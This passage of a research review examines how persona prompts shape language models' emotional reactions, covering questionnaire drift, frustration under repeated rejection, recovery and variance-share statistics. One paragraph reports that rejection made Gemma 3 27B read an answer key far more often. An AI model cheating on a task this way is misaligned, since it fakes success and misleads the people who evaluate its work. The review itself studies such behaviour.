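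Another explanation is that the highly neurotic persona started at 55 out of 60, so its score could hardly rise. Its score also fell by 2.7 points after graduation and 2.9 after marriage, so the fall after divorce wasn't a reaction to divorce and seems to happen whenever this persona retakes the test. Compared with graduation, divorce added 3.8 points to the medium persona's score and almost nothing to the high one's.

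Even the low persona's score rose only about half as much as GPT-4o mini's did without a written persona, which was 11.6 points. If both figures use the same scale, writing a persona into the prompt makes the questionnaire answers steadier.

### One personality prompt in four conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, studied conversations instead of questionnaires. Each agent's prompt set one Big Five trait high or low. The highly neurotic agent, for instance, was anxious, moody and easily stressed. With the same prompt, each agent had four kinds of conversation with an agent that had no persona:

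- **Ice-breaking.** The agent answered casual questions about itself.
- **Negotiation.** As a buyer, it demanded a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed.
- **Group decision.** The two agents had to agree on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a fire.
- **Empathy.** The agent replied to someone in distress, such as a person who had failed an exam again.

A language model rated the agents' emotional tone as pleasant and lively in ice-breaking, unpleasant and moderately activated in negotiation, and more mixed in the group decision. In the empathy task, their tone was pleasant and calm, so they seem to have comforted their partners instead of sounding sad themselves.

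Counts of emotional words, by contrast, varied with the persona but hardly with the context. Negative words made up 2.5 percent of the highly neurotic agents' text in all four settings, and between 4.1 and 4.3 percent of the emotionally stable agents' text. One would expect the neurotic agents to use more negative words, so the paper may have swapped the two labels, but that would not change which factor mattered more. The two results could both be right, because "I want my money back today" is hostile without containing an emotional word. But a study using only word counts would have missed most of the effect of context.

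Behaviour changed as well. The table shows how often the two agents reached an agreement.

| Persona | Negotiation | Group decision |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 20% | 90% |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 70% |
| High neuroticism | 0% | 90% |
| Low neuroticism | 10% | 30% |

Highly neurotic agents reached agreement less often than stable ones in the negotiation (0 versus 10 percent) but far more often in the group decision (90 versus 30 percent). Every rate is a multiple of ten, so there may have been only ten conversations per condition, and the difference in the negotiation could be a single conversation. The difference in the group decision is less likely to be due to chance. Agreeable buyers gave up more than 40 percent of their refund by the end of the negotiation, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10 percent.

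The context also affected how easy it was to tell the personas apart. When a language model rated the agents' personalities, the differences were clearest in ice-breaking and the group decision, and weaker in the negotiation and empathy tasks. A persona that is obvious in small talk may therefore be much less visible in the emotional conversations an investigator cares about.

### When the persona stops being an independent baseline

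These results are a problem for studies that measure the persona after the emotional context has begun. Suppose two agents have the same base model and instructions, but one has spent the morning reading about layoffs and the other about gardening. Both take a personality questionnaire and then read an alarming post. The first agent scores higher on neuroticism and writes a more frightened reply. The agents have the same persona, so the morning's reading may have caused both the score and the reply, even though neuroticism seems to have predicted the reaction.

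The investigator can avoid this by using the written persona as the measure, or by giving the questionnaire in a separate session before any emotional material. Whether the persona later changed is a separate question. The change could be a temporary state that affects the agent's replies, a difference only in how it answers questionnaires, or a lasting shift in its character.

A language model's weights normally stay the same during a conversation, so only text carries over from one moment to the next, either in the conversation or in notes that the agent saves to its memory. Time alone doesn't change the model, so a delayed retest measures the effect of what the agent has read, written and saved in the meantime. The table shows the agent's predicted replies to new emotional material under each possibility.

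| When the investigator tests the replies | Temporary state | Only questionnaire answers changed | Lasting drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the emotional event | Changed | Unchanged | Changed |
| After a return to neutral conversation | Back to baseline | Unchanged | Still changed |
| In a fresh session with saved memory, including a delayed retest | Back to baseline | Unchanged | Still changed |
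| In a fresh session without memory | Back to baseline | Unchanged | Back to baseline, unless further training changed the model |

Some cases will fall between these columns. A change may persist through neutral conversation but disappear in a fresh session, because it lasts only while the upsetting text is in the context window. PTCBench can't distinguish these possibilities, since the model retook the questionnaire with the divorce still in its prompt.

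A model's questionnaire answers can also stay stable while its behaviour changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms and compared their self-reports with observers' ratings during long conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the self-reports changed by at most 0.2 points on average, but the observers' ratings of the strongest persona fell by 3.5 points. Because a persona can fade during a long conversation, a test for emotional drift needs an equally long neutral conversation as a control.

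*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) makes a related distinction between stability within a conversation and stability between conversations. An agent may start every conversation the same way and then drift, or it may stay steady within each conversation but differ from one to the next. A single conversation, however long, can't reveal differences between conversations.

### Repeated rejection

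Some of the clearest evidence of a growing emotional reaction comes from models with their default character. Experiments are especially useful here because conversation logs alone can't easily separate a model's character from the way its users treat it. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) found that users' hostility varied thirteenfold between models, mostly because the models attracted different users. Within conversations, users were more likely to be hostile just after the model had apologised, but models that apologised more faced less hostility overall.

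In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) scripted the user's side of the conversation. They gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer, often with only a neutral request to try again. A language model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10.

Gemma 3 27B's average frustration score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns. The first reply came before any rejection, so 1.5 is the baseline and the four-point rise is the reaction to the rejections and the growing conversation. More than 70 percent of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of at least 5, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. In one reply Gemma called its performance "absolutely abysmal", and others broke down into incoherent text.

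This reaction seems to belong to the character that Gemma's training produced. Soligo and colleagues also tested versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When these versions continued the same partly written replies, they expressed roughly similar amounts of frustration. The further training increased expressed frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

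Telling a model to be calm can leave much of its default character's reaction in place. When researchers told Gemma that it was naturally calm and centred, and added encouragement to each rejection, its average frustration in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 percent of replies still scored at least 5.

Rejection may affect more than the wording of replies. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that rejection made Gemma 3 27B read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. They propose testing whether a state produced in one setting predicts behaviour in others. For example, an investigator could reject an agent's answers to a puzzle and then show it an unrelated alarming post. If the agent reacted more strongly than one whose answers had been accepted, the rejection would have changed more than its comments about the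 puzzle.

A single frustration score can also make different kinds of reaction look the same. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts both self-deprecating collapse and hostility toward the user as losing composure, although the two would cause a company quite different problems.

### Recovery

An agent that is hard to upset may still be slow to recover. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, which reduced the share of highly frustrated replies from 35 to 0.3 percent. When they had the trained model continue replies that were already extremely frustrated, 38 percent of its continuations still scored at least 5 for frustration. No model recovered consistently in this test.

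*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) reports that a relaxation exercise partly reversed a rise in GPT-4's anxiety scores. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, GPT-4 averaged 30.8 at first, 67.8 after reading accounts of traumatic experiences, and 44.4 when the exercise followed the account. The exercise reversed about 63 percent of the increase. Neutral text reduced the score less, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

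The traumatic account was still in the prompt when GPT-4 answered. The frustrated text also stayed in the prompt in Soligo and colleagues' test. Both experiments therefore show how well a model recovers while the upsetting text is still present, not whether it stays upset in a later session. Ben-Zion and colleagues also measured only GPT-4's questionnaire answers, not how it replied to anyone.

The definition of recovery matters as well. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) defines the turn at which an agent recovers as

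t_r = min{t > t_min | v_t > 0},

where v_t is valence at turn t and t_min is the turn with the lowest valence. In words, the agent recovers when its valence first rises above zero after its worst moment. This is a poor fit for comparing personas. An agent with a baseline of −0.1 might never count as recovered, while one with a baseline of 0.6 would count as recovered at 0.01. Replacing zero with a value close to each agent's own baseline would solve this.

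Tracking more than one emotion is also useful. In one condition of an experiment in *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026), valence recovered by 41 percent after brief negative shocks, but stress by only 8 percent. Positive and negative emotions may also fade at different speeds. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that internal traces of a user's anger and fear lasted longer than those of joy in two small models.

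### Adapting to the situation can be part of a character

Han, Kwon and Gratch respond to the worry that context changes the persona by drawing on Whole Trait Theory, which grew out of Fleeson's view of a trait as a distribution of momentary states. On this view, someone who is talkative at a party and quiet at a funeral hasn't changed character. An agent that is playful in small talk and firm in a dispute may likewise be showing one character in two situations. Han, Kwon and Gratch think this explanation fits their results better than inconsistency does.

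The reply is reasonable, but without some limit it could justify any change. If adaptation is part of an agent's character, the agent should adapt in much the same way when a similar situation recurs, and return to its usual manner when the situation ends. Agents with different personas should also adapt differently; otherwise, the pattern may come from the base model. Han, Kwon and Gratch showed that the same prompt produces different behaviour in different settings. They didn't run the more direct test of returning an agent to an earlier setting after an upsetting one.

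An emotional pattern can be consistent without being desirable. Gemma showed distress under rejection across several kinds of question and tones of rejection, so this distress is a fairly dependable part of the model's default character. A developer who wants a calm agent therefore needs to specify and test how it behaves when a user keeps rejecting its work, as well as how it sounds in ordinary conversations.

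## Dividing the variation between persona, situation and their interaction

Changing only the persona or only the stimulus shows whether that factor matters, but not how its effect compares with the other's. To compare them, an investigator can show every stimulus to every persona and calculate the share of the variation in reactions associated with each, such as "persona accounts for 47 percent". Published shares for language models range from less than 1 percent to more than 90 percent. Much of that difference comes from the researchers' choice of personas and situations.

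### The model

The usual model writes each reaction as a sum:

reaction = overall mean + persona effect + stimulus effect + persona-by-stimulus effect + error

- **Overall mean.** This is the average reaction across all the personas and stimuli in the experiment.
- **Persona effect.** This is how far one persona's average, taken over all the stimuli, lies from the overall mean.
- **Stimulus effect.** This is how far the average reaction to one stimulus, taken over all the personas, lies from the overall mean.
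- **Persona-by-stimulus effect.** Statisticians call this the interaction. It is what remains of a persona's average reaction to a particular stimulus after accounting for the three terms above. An agent that is calm about most things but panics about fire has a large one.
- **Error.** This is the chance variation between runs with the same persona and the same stimulus.

Separating the interaction from random error requires more than one reply for each combination of persona and stimulus. Suppose a nervous agent's only reply to a fire alert scores two points higher for fear than the persona and stimulus effects predict. The agent may be especially afraid of fires, or the high score may be due to chance. If twenty more replies, each from a fresh session, also average two points above the prediction, the excess is due to the interaction.

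Even with repeats, some chance variation remains in each average. If an investigator averages n replies for each combination of persona and situation, the variance left after removing the persona and situation effects is the interaction variance plus 1/n of the error variance. The investigator can estimate the error variance from the spread among the repeats, divide it by n, and subtract the result to get the interaction variance.

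### A worked example

Durupinar's average valence scores for a stable and a neurotic character in four scenes are enough to show the calculation. The overall mean of the eight scores is −0.166. The stable character averages −0.005 and the neurotic one −0.328, so their persona effects are +0.161 and −0.161. The table gives the remaining effects.

| Scene | Stimulus effect | Interaction, neurotic character | Interaction, stable character |
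|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | +0.141 | +0.056 | −0.056 |
| Alarm | −0.234 | −0.039 | +0.039 |
| Joy | +0.176 | −0.029 | +0.029 |
| Anger | −0.084 | +0.011 | −0.011 |

For the neurotic character in the alarm scene, the terms add up to −0.166 − 0.161 − 0.234 − 0.039 = −0.60, the character's average valence there.

The next step is to square each effect, so that positive and negative values don't cancel, then add up the squares over the eight combinations. These totals are called sums of squares.

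| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.208 | 47% |
| Stimulus | 0.225 | 51% |
| Interaction | 0.011 | 2.5% |

The table has no error row because the calculation uses averages of 40 responses. Individual responses varied so little that using them instead of averages would give error a share of only about 2 percent. That is still close to the interaction's share, so one response per combination would not have been enough to separate the interaction from error.

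The drop in valence from the calm scene to the alarm scene was about two thirds larger for the neurotic character than for the stable one, yet the interaction accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation. This share is small partly because effects are squared, so an effect a quarter the size of another contributes only a sixteenth as much.

The rest of the mismatch arises because the persona effect measures the difference between the characters' averages over all four scenes, rather than their difference at baseline. The average valence gap is 0.32, of which 0.21 was already present in the calm scene. The remaining 0.11 is extra reactivity averaged over the scenes, which the persona effect also includes. The interaction share alone therefore can't measure how much the characters differ in reactivity.

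### The same model with different shares

Durupinar's two characters had neuroticism scores of 0.15 and 0.85, a difference of 0.7. If the experiment had used 0.45 and 0.55 instead, and neuroticism has a linear effect, the persona effects would be a seventh as large and their squares a forty-ninth as large. The sum of squares for persona would fall from 0.208 to 0.004, while the sum for the stimulus would stay at 0.225. Persona's share would therefore drop from 47 percent to about 2 percent, even though the base model would be just as sensitive to neuroticism as before.

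The choice of scenes matters just as much. With the original characters but only the alarm and anger scenes, which are both unpleasant, persona's share of the variation rises to 83 percent and the stimulus's share falls to 15 percent. The wide range of da Silva and colleagues' photographs also helped keep their persona share below 1 percent.

A variance share therefore describes the chosen personas and stimuli as well as the agent. It also depends on the amount of error, which is partly the investigator's choice. In Durupinar's test, the same prompt gave no variation at a temperature of 0. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same average valence gap between the characters as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but its responses were about three times as variable, so persona would explain a smaller share of the variance in its single responses. A difference in points on the original scale is easier to compare across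 studies, and investigators should report it alongside any share.

### Estimating baseline and reactivity directly

A random-slope model comes closer to the question about emotional reactions. It gives each persona its own baseline and its own reactivity:

reaction = (b₀ + u₀) + (b₁ + u₁) × intensity + error

Intensity is 0 for a neutral stimulus and rises with the stimulus's emotional strength, which people could rate in advance. The average baseline is b₀, and u₀ is how far a given persona's baseline lies from it. The average reactivity is b₁, and u₁ is how far the persona's reactivity lies from that average. If u₀ varies a lot across personas but u₁ hardly varies, personas shift the baseline but have little effect on reactivity.

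The word "random" means the model treats the personas as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. The model also pulls the estimate for a persona with few replies toward the average, so a couple of odd replies won't make that persona look unusually reactive. Two personas are too few to estimate that variation well, and a few dozen would be much better.

The investigator can then add a trait score to see what it predicts. With only Durupinar's two characters and the calm and alarm scenes, the fixed part of such a model is

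valence = 0.08 − 0.21N − 0.28A − 0.19NA,

where N is 1 for the neurotic character and A is 1 for the alarm scene. The coefficient −0.21 is the effect of neuroticism on the baseline, and −0.19 is its effect on reactivity. This reading depends on giving the neutral scene the value 0. Some analysts subtract the average intensity from every stimulus first, and then the coefficient of N describes a stimulus of average intensity instead of the baseline.

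A single slope also assumes that a persona's reaction grows linearly with intensity and that all emotional stimuli lie on one scale. Threats and insults, for example, may need separate slopes. Each stimulus should also have its own term, because otherwise a hundred replies to one badly worded post would count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

### Intraclass correlation

Researchers often report persona's share as an intraclass correlation, or ICC:

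ICC = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within personas)

The intraclass correlation is the expected correlation between two replies drawn at random from the same persona. A value of 0 means that two replies from the same persona are no more alike than two replies from different personas, and a value of 1 means that each persona always reacts in the same way.

The ICC measures consistency across situations if the stimuli vary within each persona, and repeatability of the scores if the investigator repeats the same test. The same set of agents can have a very low ICC for consistency and a very high one for repeatability.

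### Police officers with a persona share of 4 percent

Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide such a case in *Measure what Matters*. They used situational judgment tests, in which respondents read about a realistic problem and say what they would do. The personas were invented police officers, each with a demographic profile, a story inspired by a police memoir and one of eight character types, such as the tough cop or the lazy one. In one problem, the officer's patrol car knocks over a mailbox and nobody sees it. Each problem offered six actions, one for each trait in HEXACO, a personality model similar to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility.

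Across 150,000 pairs of persona and scenario, persona accounted for 3.75 percent of the variation in the action the model chose, and scenario accounted for 38.93 percent. The remaining 57.32 percent was unexplained. The persona share is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since shuffling the persona labels rarely produced a share that large (p = 0.002).

Yet when Yost and colleagues repeated the test, the personas' trait scores had ICCs between 0.87 and 0.99. These scores combine choices over many scenarios, and combining them removes most of the variation that hides a small persona effect. When every persona faces the same n scenarios, persona's share of the variation in the averages is roughly

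persona / (persona + unexplained / n).

With the published figures, this is 6 percent for a single scenario and about 91 percent for an average over 150 scenarios. Knowing the officers' characters would therefore barely help to predict one decision, but it would help a great deal to predict a pattern of decisions.

The unexplained variation includes both interaction and error. Yost and colleagues could have separated the two using the five responses they had for each pair, but they kept only the most common one. They argue that the unexplained variation is more than noise, because only 5.3 percent of the pairs had a tie for the most common response. This is weak evidence, since a model that splits three to two between two actions is quite inconsistent but has no tie. They are right, though, that an interaction would also be a contribution of the persona, so 3.75 percent may understate how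 much the persona matters.

A more basic problem with the shares is also that a variance needs numbers, and the actions are categories with no natural order. Yost and colleagues report a total variance of 2.40, and numbering the six traits from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order gives almost the same figure, 2.37. If they did this, they treated openness as five times as far from agreeableness as conscientiousness is, and a different numbering would have given different shares.

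The study also provides little evidence about emotion, because the personas chose the action that expressed emotionality, such as worrying about a reprimand, only about 2 percent of the time.

### ADHD personas with a share of 90 percent

*Stable Personas* reports the opposite pattern. Its four conditions were no persona and personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. In the first experiment, each agent described a typical workday and rated its own symptoms from 0 to 36. Three language models, acting as observers, then rated the description on a matching scale. Persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variation in the self-reports and 89.5 percent in the observers' ratings. In the second experiment, which used 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner, the figures were 90.8 and 80.3 percent.

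Situations didn't vary in either experiment, apart from the natural drift of the conversations, so the analysis couldn't estimate a stimulus effect. It could compare persona only with differences between base models, prompt wordings and runs. The outcome was also very close to the instructions, since a prompt that described frequent ADHD symptoms led to a high score on a scale of ADHD symptoms. The paper treats the large persona share as confirmation that the prompts worked, and bases its claim of stability on the small unexplained share, about 7 percent in the first experiment.

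The personas also differed widely in their average self-ratings, which ranged from 1.2 for the low persona to 29.0 for the high one. Observers' ratings averaged 0.4 for the low persona, 15.6 for the moderate one and 20.0 for the high one. The published averages and spreads imply that if the experiment had included only the moderate and high personas, persona would have accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in observers' ratings instead of about 90 percent, with no change in the agents' behavior.

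| Source | Personas | Outcome | Did situations vary? | Persona share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durupinar | Low and high neuroticism | Valence | Yes, four scenes | 47%, from the averages |
| Yost and colleagues | Police officers of eight character types | Choice among six actions | Yes, many policing problems | 3.75% |
| *Stable Personas* | None, or low, moderate or high ADHD symptoms | Self-rated symptoms | No | 92.3% and 90.8% |
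| *Stable Personas* | The same | Symptoms rated by language models | No | 89.5% and 80.3% |

These figures are compatible. A persona can explain most of the variation in a direct measure of what its prompt describes and still contribute little to a choice among six sensible actions in a mailbox accident. For emotional replies, the most useful test falls between these two cases, with realistic personas, a range of emotional and neutral posts, and an outcome that the prompt doesn't state outright.

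### Strong reactions behind a small average effect

Personas can react very differently even when the persona effect is near zero. Suppose one agent scores 8 out of 10 for fear after a fire alert and 2 after an insult, while another scores 2 after the alert and 8 after the insult. Both agents average 5, and so do both stimuli. The persona and stimulus shares are therefore zero, and the interaction accounts for all the variation. Anyone who knew which agent was reacting to which stimulus could still predict its score very well.

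GPT-4o mini came fairly close to this in Durupinar's test, where its two characters differed noticeably in valence only in the anger scene. If we treat the tiny gaps in the other three scenes as zero, the interaction's sum of squares is three times the persona's. Han, Kwon and Gratch's personas also show an interaction, since they were harder to tell apart in negotiation and empathy conversations than in small talk.

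People's answers to surveys follow this pattern strongly. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used a dataset in which 2,057 people answered questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. For each of 49 questions, they subtracted the average answer, which removes what corresponds here to the stimulus effect. They then divided the remaining variation into three parts:

- A person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, if it appeared on both occasions, accounted for 6.4 percent.
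- A person's particular answer to a particular question, beyond that tendency, accounted for 54.8 percent if it appeared on both occasions.
- Noise, meaning whatever changed between the occasions, accounted for 38.8 percent.

The particular answers therefore accounted for about 8.5 times as much of the variation as the general tendency, and they were not random, because people gave similar ones a month later. This is the interaction, and measuring it required repeated answers. With only one answer per question, the 54.8 percent and the 38.8 percent would have merged into an unexplained 93.6 percent.

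Once the scenario effect is removed from Yost and colleagues' figures for the police officers, persona accounts for 6.1 percent of the variation, almost the same as the 6.4 percent for people. The match may well be a coincidence, because the questions differed and the numbering of the actions is doubtful. But a low persona share does not by itself show that agents are less consistent than people.

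The similarity doesn't extend to the interaction. Ahn and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4.1 mini could predict the same people's answers from personas built from their other survey responses. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the stable answers to particular questions. A person's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of those stable answers, which means that much of what the model missed was predictable.

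Adding detail to the persona improved predictions only slightly. In a second dataset, predictions from GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 percent of people's deviations from the average answer with an empty persona, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with a full record of earlier surveys. Training two models on people's answers made them worse at predicting the answers particular to a person. For one model, training brought the spread of its answers close to that of people's answers but moved its average answers further from theirs.

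The model did much better when the persona contained something relevant. On ten questions about support for policies, its predictions of people's particular answers accounted for 13.4 percent of the variation in their deviations. On 29 other questions, they accounted for only 0.4 percent, although people's particular answers were about as stable there. Ahn and colleagues say they can't tell whether the personas lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. The result suggests that a persona detail such as "lost a home to a fire" might predict an agent's emotional reaction to a fire alert better than several more pages of general biography.

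Ahn and colleagues also found that a model can look accurate without any information about the person. Predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. An agent's emotional replies can look accurate for the same reason. Nearly everyone dislikes a flood, so an agent that sounds upset about one will seem to match almost anyone it imitates. An investigator should subtract the average reaction to each stimulus before judging whether the persona predicted anything.

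Their data are survey answers, including policy views and choices in experiments, so the exact shares may not hold for emotions. Still, they give a rough estimate of how much behavior depends on the particular combination of person and situation, the part that Harry and Feng argue no fixed persona can reproduce.

### How much the same person varies

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) provide another human benchmark in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They took three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 users, with each user's posts coming from different communities. They extracted psychological features from every post in two ways, one using word lists and the other using GPT-4o. GPT-4o then used the features to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's author. Across 26 scales, including the Big Five, the ICC averaged 0.26 with the word lists and 0.28 with the language model, so 72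 to 74 percent of the variation was between posts by the same person.

Harry and colleagues interpret this as showing that state matters more than trait, but the within-person figure also includes measurement error. This error may be large, because the two methods' scores for the same trait in the same post had an average correlation of only 0.06. The researchers attribute the low correlation to differences in calibration, but that explanation is weak because a correlation doesn't change when one method scores everyone higher or uses a wider range.

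The between-person share is probably also too high. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that with only three posts per user, chance inflates the differences between users' averages, and they call 26 percent a likely upper bound. Chance could account for nearly all of that 26 percent. The average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score. If the researchers compared the variance of users' averages directly with the variance within users, purely random scores would give an ICC of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25. Their ICCs for individual scales ranged from 0.25 to 0.31.

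Some of the variation within users reflects their situation. As the researchers predicted, posts in a community about suicide scored higher for neuroticism than posts in a general one, and posts about personal finance scored higher for concern with security. But the study doesn't show how much of the 72 to 74 percent reflects situation. The estimates that 18 to 33 percent of the variation in momentary Big Five states is between people remain a safer benchmark for agents.

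### What the "state-blind" experiment tested

Harry and colleagues also conclude that language models are "state-blind", meaning that they respond in much the same way whatever the user's psychological state. They give the example of a student who gets nearly the same reply to a panicked email as to a confident one, but their experiment did not test this.

The experiment gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B six psychological profiles, including a distressed, vulnerable one and a driven, assertive one. The prompt told the model that it was the person in the profile and should answer authentically as that person. The model had no distressed user to respond to. In this report's terms, the profiles were prompted personas, and the experiment measured whether changing the persona changed the answers.

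The 127 questions were mostly unemotional. Seventy-seven asked for opinions, such as whether commercialism threatens our culture, and 50 posed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that their haircut looks bad. Harry and colleagues measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. The average similarity between conditions was 0.77 for Llama, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Qwen.

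High similarity is unsurprising when two answers discuss the same haircut. An anxious answer and a breezy one could still score as very similar if they gave the same advice, so the measure can easily miss a change in emotional tone. When asked whether military strength ensures peace, Llama's distressed character wondered "Am I overthinking this?", while its skeptical character laughed at the idea.

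The researchers' main evidence that the models didn't distinguish between profiles is that all six profiles moved the answers about equally far from those given without a profile. The differences in distance narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). But an anxious answer and a confident one can be equally far from a neutral answer and still differ greatly from each other. Answers under different profiles differed from each other almost as much as they differed from answers given without a profile.

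Each model also answered each question only once under each condition, so the study can't separate a profile's effect on a particular question from chance. A direct test of state-blindness would keep the agent's persona fixed, send the same request several times in both panicked and calm wording, and score the emotion in the replies. The comparison of patients with a brain aneurysm came closer to such a test, and in it Gemini 3 Pro adjusted its tone to what the user feared.

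## Whether persona-prompted reactions match those of people with the same traits

A prompt that describes a neurotic character may make an agent write more fearfully, but that doesn't show that neurotic people react the same way. They might be only slightly more fearful than other people, or they might get angry instead. Checking this requires reactions to the same stimuli from people with measured traits. The few studies with such data offer little evidence that trait prompts reproduce individual people's reactions, and some suggest that agents exaggerate the differences between people.

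There is good evidence that personas change reactions. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had models rate emotional scenarios on 17 appraisal dimensions. Big Five personas changed the ratings much more than nationality personas or third-person scenarios did. Not every model responds this way, since neuroticism barely affected GPT-4o mini in most of Durupinar's scenes.

Persona-prompted agents match people only if a trait changes their reactions in the same direction and by a similar amount. Suppose that, after an alarming post, people low in neuroticism score 5 out of 10 for fear and people high in it score 6. If the corresponding agents score 3 and 8, their average is the same as the people's, and the more neurotic agents are also more fearful. But the trait's effect is five times as large in the agents, which a study that compared only averages would miss.

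### How much characteristics explain in people

To measure how much readers' characteristics matter to their reactions, Hu and Collier (2025, *iNews*) had 291 people in the UK each rate about 50 Facebook news posts for valence, arousal and dominance on scales from 1 to 7. Forty-seven reader characteristics explained 15.2 percent of the variation in arousal ratings, slightly more than the 13.1 percent that the posts explained.

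This is a substantial share, but personality accounts for only part of it, because the characteristics also included age, politics, trust in news outlets and answers to a questionnaire about emotional reactivity. With 291 readers, even 47 irrelevant characteristics would explain roughly three percentage points by chance.

The 15.2 percent also describes readers' general level of arousal across all the posts, not how they respond to particular kinds of news. When Hu and Collier replaced the characteristics with each reader's identity, which captures everything about that general level, the model explained 31.7 percent of the variation, including the part explained by the posts. The remaining 68.3 percent is noise and individual readers' reactions to particular posts, which fits the large within-person variation in other studies. Readers also agreed much more about valence than about arousal,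 so their characteristics may matter less for valence.

Hu and Collier then had seven models predict the arousal ratings of 30 of these readers. The table shows how often two of the models predicted the exact rating from a text description of the post.

| Model and information | Without the reader's profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 27.5% |
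| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 32 of the reader's earlier ratings | 42.1% | 44.4% |

Most of the models did better with profiles, but GPT-4o did worse unless it saw a screenshot of the post. For Gemini, a reader's earlier ratings helped more than the profile, though adding the profile to the ratings still helped a little. This agrees with the evidence that past behaviour is the better guide.

The gain from the profile may come from the model giving more typical ratings rather than from information about the particular reader. Giving the model another reader's profile would show how much of the gain depends on having the right one.

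### Whether people with similar traits react alike

If traits shape emotional reactions, people with similar traits should react alike. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-E2*, collected data that seems well suited to testing this. They measured the personalities of 36 people, who each read the same 3,111 short descriptions of events from news, social media and everyday life. After each one, the readers labeled what they felt as one of six emotions or neutral, which gave about 112,000 labels.

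Yang and colleagues sorted the readers into six groups so that those in each group had similar Big Five scores. They then compared agreement within each group with agreement between the group and other readers.

| People in the group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.1% | 35.1% | 26.0 |
| 4 | 57.6% | 37.6% | 20.0 |
| 5 | 54.8% | 37.1% | 17.7 |
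| 6 | 54.7% | 40.4% | 14.4 |
| 7 | 57.3% | 43.4% | 13.9 |
| 11 | 49.4% | 41.1% | 8.3 |

Agreement was higher within every group, and Yang and colleagues conclude that personality shapes people's disagreements. But the gap shrinks steadily as the groups get larger, which suggests another explanation. If agreement means choosing the group's most common emotion, members are more likely to agree because their own choices determine which emotion that is. In a group of three, for example, at least one member always chose the most common emotion.

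This advantage can be large even if personality has no effect. Suppose everyone has the same 50 percent chance of choosing one emotion and chances of 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of choosing four others. In random groups of three, an average of 61 percent of members would choose their group's most common emotion, compared with 36 percent of other people. The real figures for the group of three are almost identical.

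Yang and colleagues say they equalised the sample sizes, but that wouldn't remove the advantage if the outsiders' responses didn't help determine which emotion counted. They also sorted the same people by the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. One type with five members had a gap of 17.6 points, almost the same as the gap for the five-member Big Five group. Group size seems to predict the gap better than personality does. One could test for a personality effect by repeatedly sorting the 36 readers into random groups of the same sizes and checking whether the personality groups have larger gaps than the random ones.

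The sample also limits how widely the results apply, since all the readers were from China, aged 18 to 25 and recruited through university channels. The events were chosen using a language model's scores of candidate events, which gave the most weight to how differently the model expected people with different personalities to react. This should make personality look more important than it is for ordinary events, and it builds the model's assumptions about personality into the test.

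### Predicting reactions when personality should matter

Yang and colleagues next selected 413 events on which people within each personality group seemed to agree, but the groups seemed to differ. Traits should help most on these events, because the right answer is supposed to depend on the reader's personality. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 identified the emotion on a test drawn from them.

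| Prompt | First guess correct | Either of two guesses correct |
|---|---|---|
| No traits | 29% | 49% |
| Big Five scores | 27% | 56% |
| Big Five scores, with step-by-step reasoning | 31% | 55% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 100 cases, so the first-guess scores differ by only two answers in either direction. The second column looks more promising. Yang and colleagues suggest that models get close to the right emotion but can't identify it exactly.

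However, the prompts differed in more than the traits. Both prompts with Big Five scores told the model to decide first whether the reaction was positive, negative or neutral, and then to choose both guesses from that category. The prompt without traits didn't include this step, and the step alone may have improved the second guess. On 100 random events, traits made almost no difference to the first guess (35 percent without, 36 percent with), and the two-guess score fell from 56 percent without traits to 54 percent with them.

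The low scores may not be entirely the model's fault. To decide whether a group agreed about an event, Yang and colleagues calculated

consensus = 1 − H / log K,

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the group's answers are, and K is presumably the number of possible labels. The score is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are spread evenly over all the labels. The cut-off was only 0.3. With seven labels, three people who choose three different emotions score 0.44, so the smallest group would pass even when its members completely disagreed. Some of the differences between groups may therefore be chance, which no model could predict from traits.

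### Convincing explanations

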